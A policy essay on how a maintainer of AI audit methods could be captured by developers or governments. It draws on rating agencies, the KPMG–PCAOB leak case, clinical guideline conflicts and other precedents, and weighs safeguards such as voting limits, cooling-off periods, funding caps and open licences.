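Capture through expertise is harder to see. The maintainer's staff may need a developer's engineers to tell them whether a new test is practical. If the engineers honestly think it is too demanding, and nobody else knows enough to disagree, the maintainer never adds it. A version history lists only changes, so the maintainer should also publish the proposals it rejected or never acted on. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City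 law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change much of what employers did.

Staff members' career hopes can affect the thresholds they support. Suppose the maintainer forbids a headline time horizon when the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, and a staff member who hopes to join a developer argues for raising the limit to fifty times. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimates ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, would then probably qualify for a headline number. There are reasonable arguments for many such limits, so the staff member might not notice that the hope of a job influenced their choice.

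Shared culture can have a similar effect even when no job is in prospect. In Carpenter and Moss's collection, the law professor James Kwak argued that financial regulators tended to adopt the views of people they identified with, knew socially or considered more successful. A maintainer whose staff and friends all worked in AI companies might treat overestimating danger as a worse mistake than underestimating it, and write every entry accordingly.

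Developers also gain influence over a maintainer that needs access from them, a criticism Bak-Coleman made of the nonprofit evaluators. One sign would be a maintainer that acts quickly on faults researchers find in open models, whose developers can't withdraw access, but waits for more evidence when the model belongs to a company that gives the maintainer logs.

Political capture would more often affect what the knowledge base covers. A new government might leave existing entries alone but stop work on a subject, much as CAISI stopped publishing safety reports on particular systems. Scholl doubts that a technical institution can avoid this by keeping to the facts. He notes that the facts showing vaccines are safe have not kept them out of politics.

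Any of these decisions could have an innocent explanation, so correction times would give better evidence of capture. If the maintainer usually took two weeks to fix a test that made models look too dangerous and six months to fix one that made them look too safe, it would have to explain the difference. Anyone could calculate those times if the maintainer published the date of each fault report, the direction of the error and the date of the decision.

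### Seventeen interviews on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of capture in AI policy. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from the US government, universities, research organisations, think tanks and other civil society groups, including four with people from the EU and UK. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert looked at a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

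| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems and measures people discuss) | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic researchers | 10 |
| Control of information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

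Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. Most also thought US policy on general-purpose AI had not yet been captured. They disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and industry mattered, though some expected it to become a larger problem once there were rules to enforce.

Some of these examples involve work close to a maintainer's. One expert complained that companies treat the diversity of people in generated images as the main measure of ethical AI, when it covers almost none of the problems. Another said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have better data than their critics. An EU expert suspected that some companies were deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. Auditors can also pick up the industry's views at conferences both attend.

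These results suggest that money isn't the whole problem, but they don't show that it matters less than ideas. The counts record which channels experts considered important, not how much each one changed policy. Companies also pay for some of the influence counted under other channels, for example by funding university laboratories. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside the United States or after governments adopt new rules.

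In a later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues examined news articles about large international AI events. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a good source for companies' public arguments, but journalists rarely learn about private job offers or tests that an institution quietly decided not to write.

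### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the financial crisis, a bank that packaged mortgages into a security paid an agency to rate that security, and could go to another agency if the bank expected a better rating. The agencies also wrote the criteria behind their ratings, so they were both maintainer and auditor.

The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) covers its examinations of three large credit rating agencies. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Finds Credit Rating Conflicts and Shortcomings* (2008), each agency barred its analysts from discussing fees with clients but let other key people in the rating process do so. The agencies did not appear to have taken steps to prevent concern for market share from influencing ratings or rating criteria. One analyst wrote that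 a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". She thought her firm's model missed much of the deal's risk.

A US Senate subcommittee later concluded that the credit rating agencies had depended on Wall Street firms for new business (Panchuk, 2011, *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*). It also found internal documents describing the raters as "beholden" to investment banks (Center for Public Integrity, *Yielding to Wall Street, raters 'drink the Kool-Aid'*).

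An older change in the same industry gives better evidence about the effect of payment. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 study. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, then raised them to about the same level once issuers paid. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, differences between the bonds can't explain the change.

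People close to the crisis also blamed other causes. The SEC chairman said in 2008 that the rating agencies had paid too little attention to conflicts of interest, but that their failings came mainly from a rapid increase in work. Raiter (2010), who ran mortgage ratings at Standard & Poor's until 2005, put the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes he listed in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*. Overwork can explain careless ratings, but not why the mistakes so often favoured the client.

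A maintainer of an AI audit knowledge base that had no clients would avoid the worst of this pressure, but the pressure would return if several maintainers competed and developers could choose whose methods their auditors used.

### Inspectors who moved to KPMG

The PCAOB, which inspects auditors of listed companies, got its funding from a compulsory levy rather than from clients, but people at the accounting firm KPMG still influenced its inspection results. The SEC describes this in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

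In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet from the team that inspected it. Before he left in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. He joined KPMG in May. Sweet testified that a senior partner soon told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". He also helped a friend, PCAOB inspector Cynthia Holder, get a job at KPMG, and she sent him a confidential document before she moved.

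In March 2016 another inspector, Jeffrey Wada, called Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. Wada had just missed a promotion, and the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that he was looking for a job at KPMG. KPMG had already signed its opinions on these clients' accounts, but it still had time to assemble the final files. Its staff used that time to review and revise the audit papers for seven banks.

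The PCAOB's inspectors then made no criticisms of how KPMG had checked banks' allowances for bad loans, an area where it had often done badly. They picked out two of the seven audits as unusually good. After KPMG reported the leak in 2017, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in that area in six.

KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by staff on training exams, according to the agency's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The criminal convictions of those involved did not stand. After a ruling in another case, prosecutors conceded that they had not proved the inspection plans were "property", as the charges required, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

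The levy protected the PCAOB's income but did not stop employees from leaking confidential information to KPMG to advance their careers. KPMG did not get any auditing standard changed, so the case is better evidence that insiders can leak secrets than that firms can influence rules. A maintainer would face the same risk with the hidden tests in its restricted annex, because a developer that hired someone with access could train its next model to pass them.

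### Company ties and medical guidelines

Doctors who write clinical guidelines do similar work to a maintainer. A panel reviews evidence, recommends treatments and revises its advice, and many panel members have consulted for companies that sell the treatments. Researchers have compared many panels with and without such ties. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 12 of these studies but could summarise their results only in words.

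Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, combined results from 21 studies. They calculated how often documents by authors with financial ties favoured a drug or device, relative to documents by authors without ties. A ratio of 1.26, for example, means that if 50 in 100 documents without ties were favourable, 63 in 100 with ties would be.

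| Type of document | Relative frequency of favourable advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Each of the four separate intervals includes 1, so none of those results alone rules out the possibility of no difference. The combined interval excludes 1, but the researchers decided to combine the documents only after planning the other analyses. All five estimates are in the same direction, so some association is likely.

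The figures can't show that company money changed anyone's mind. Companies may hire doctors who already like their products, and in 15 of the 21 studies the documents may have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. A favourable recommendation may also be right. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* concludes that how much conflicts influence recommendations remains uncertain.

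People can also favour their own profession or methods. In one study of 12 guidelines, those with radiologists among the authors recommended routine breast screening about twice as often as the others. This is weak evidence because the interval for that ratio, 0.92 to 4.77, includes no difference. But it fits the worry that evaluators who invented a test will defend it, even if no developer pays them.

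### What the safeguards can do

Most safeguards were designed with companies in mind, and some do little about governments.

| Safeguard | Against industry capture | Against political capture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote for members with relevant ties | Strongest use | Helps only if government jobs and grants count as ties | Members with ties can still shape the discussion |
| Look-back and cooling-off periods | Make it harder to trade favours for jobs | Can also cover political appointees | Fewer experts qualify |
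| Published reasons and dissents | Expose weak arguments | Expose changes made on political orders | Someone competent has to read them |
| Mixed board | Denies developers a majority | Works if several governments or bodies appoint members | Outsiders may depend on staff for technical advice |
| Cap on any one funder | Limits a single developer | Limits a single government | Funders with the same interest can act together |
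| Open licence | Others can continue the record | Others can continue the record | A successor needs money, staff and access |

**Voting limits** have the most relevant evidence. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, another version of the 2020 review, suggests that committee members with financial conflicts may be more likely to vote for a drug. In 2006, Peter Lurie and colleagues studied votes by advisers to the US drug regulator. Excluding advisers with conflicts would have lowered support for the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed the majority at any of them. A voting limit would therefore probably matter most in close decisions, which for a maintainer might include how to score runs with cheating.

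Maintainers also have to enforce their conflict-of-interest rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared medical organisations' policies with their published guidelines. Of 41 organisations that said most panel members must be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline for which most panel members disclosed company ties. A maintainer should publish each voter's ties next to the vote, so that anyone can check whether the maintainer followed its own rule.

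Disclosure alone is a weaker safeguard, because people leave out conflicts of interest. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* checked 45 Danish guidelines and found conflicts for 135 of their 254 authors, but only one guideline included a conflict statement. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts also doubted that transparency rules would be enough to limit companies' influence. The maintainer would need someone to check declarations against public records, at least for voting members.

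**Look-back and cooling-off periods** cover the jobs people hold before and after working for the maintainer. If Sweet had had to wait a year before joining KPMG, his list of planned inspections would have been out of date when he arrived. Wada was still at the PCAOB when he leaked, so a waiting period would not have stopped him, but a rule requiring him to report job talks and removing his access to KPMG's files might have.

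Research is mixed on whether officials favor firms they may later work for. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on average, pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show their skill. Long bans on such moves could therefore drive away good staff without much benefit. A maintainer might require a one-year wait only for people who had voted on tests or read the annex, and pay them during it.

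**Published reasons and dissents** make capture easier to prove under Carpenter's standard, because readers can see what the maintainer thought the public interest required. FASB, the American accounting standards board, already publishes the objections of members who vote against a standard. There seems to be no good test of whether this prevents capture. Letting members also publish a dissent when a proposal fails would at least help auditors with the hardest case, in which the maintainer never added a demanding test. Dissenters may need protection, since a developer or a minister could use the public record of their votes to decide whom to punish.

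**Mixed boards** prevent one group from winning every vote, but they don't always prevent misconduct by staff. Accountants can't hold a majority on the PCAOB's board, yet the leaks came from its staff. Outside members also need their own technical advisers, or they may have to choose between two arguments that both come from developers.

**Caps on funders** are easy to get around when the funders want the same thing. If no company could give more than 20 per cent of the budget, five developers could still provide all of it. A useful cap would limit the industry's total voluntary contributions as well as each company's. It could exempt a levy, because companies can't withhold it.

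An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are paid can make their reports more truthful. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. It also didn't test whether similar changes would work for the people who write auditors' methods.

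**An open licence** lets others copy the knowledge base, correct it and publish the result. When HashiCorp tightened the limits on using its software tool Terraform in 2023, other companies continued the last open version under the name OpenTofu. In early 2025, after a change of government, the US Environmental Protection Agency took down EJScreen, an online map of pollution and the people exposed to it, and a group of outside organisations put a copy back online.

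In both cases the successors could copy what they needed. A successor to an AI audit maintainer could copy the public methods but not the restricted annex, and developers might refuse to give it logs. Competing copies could let developers choose the scoring rule that suits them. The licence would work best as a threat, because a maintainer that expects auditors to leave after a bad decision has a reason to avoid making one.

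### When the two kinds of protection conflict

Protecting a maintainer from industry can leave it more exposed to political pressure. A government that funds the maintainer and appoints its whole board can keep developers out, but it can also change the maintainer's priorities whenever it likes. A strict ban on company ties has a similar but weaker effect, because many of the remaining experts work for governments or depend on public grants. The board could reduce this by treating an official's job as a tie when a decision affects that official's government, such as one about a model the government has bought or restricted.

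Long fixed terms protect members from dismissal by a new president, but they also protect a member who has grown too close to a developer. The founding rules could allow removal for hiding a conflict of interest or leaking from the annex, and forbid it for a technical decision. Any removal would also need the agreement of a panel chosen by several appointing bodies, so that no single government could invent an offence to remove someone.

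The hardest conflict is over who may overrule the maintainer. The SEC can reject or amend FINRA's rules, which limits how far brokers can shape them in their own interest, but the same power over AI audits would let an administration soften a test that embarrassed a favoured company. A government could instead be allowed to demand that the maintainer reconsider an entry, with both the demand and the answer published. That would be a weaker check on a maintainer already under developers' influence, so preventing industry capture would depend more on voting limits and outside appointments.
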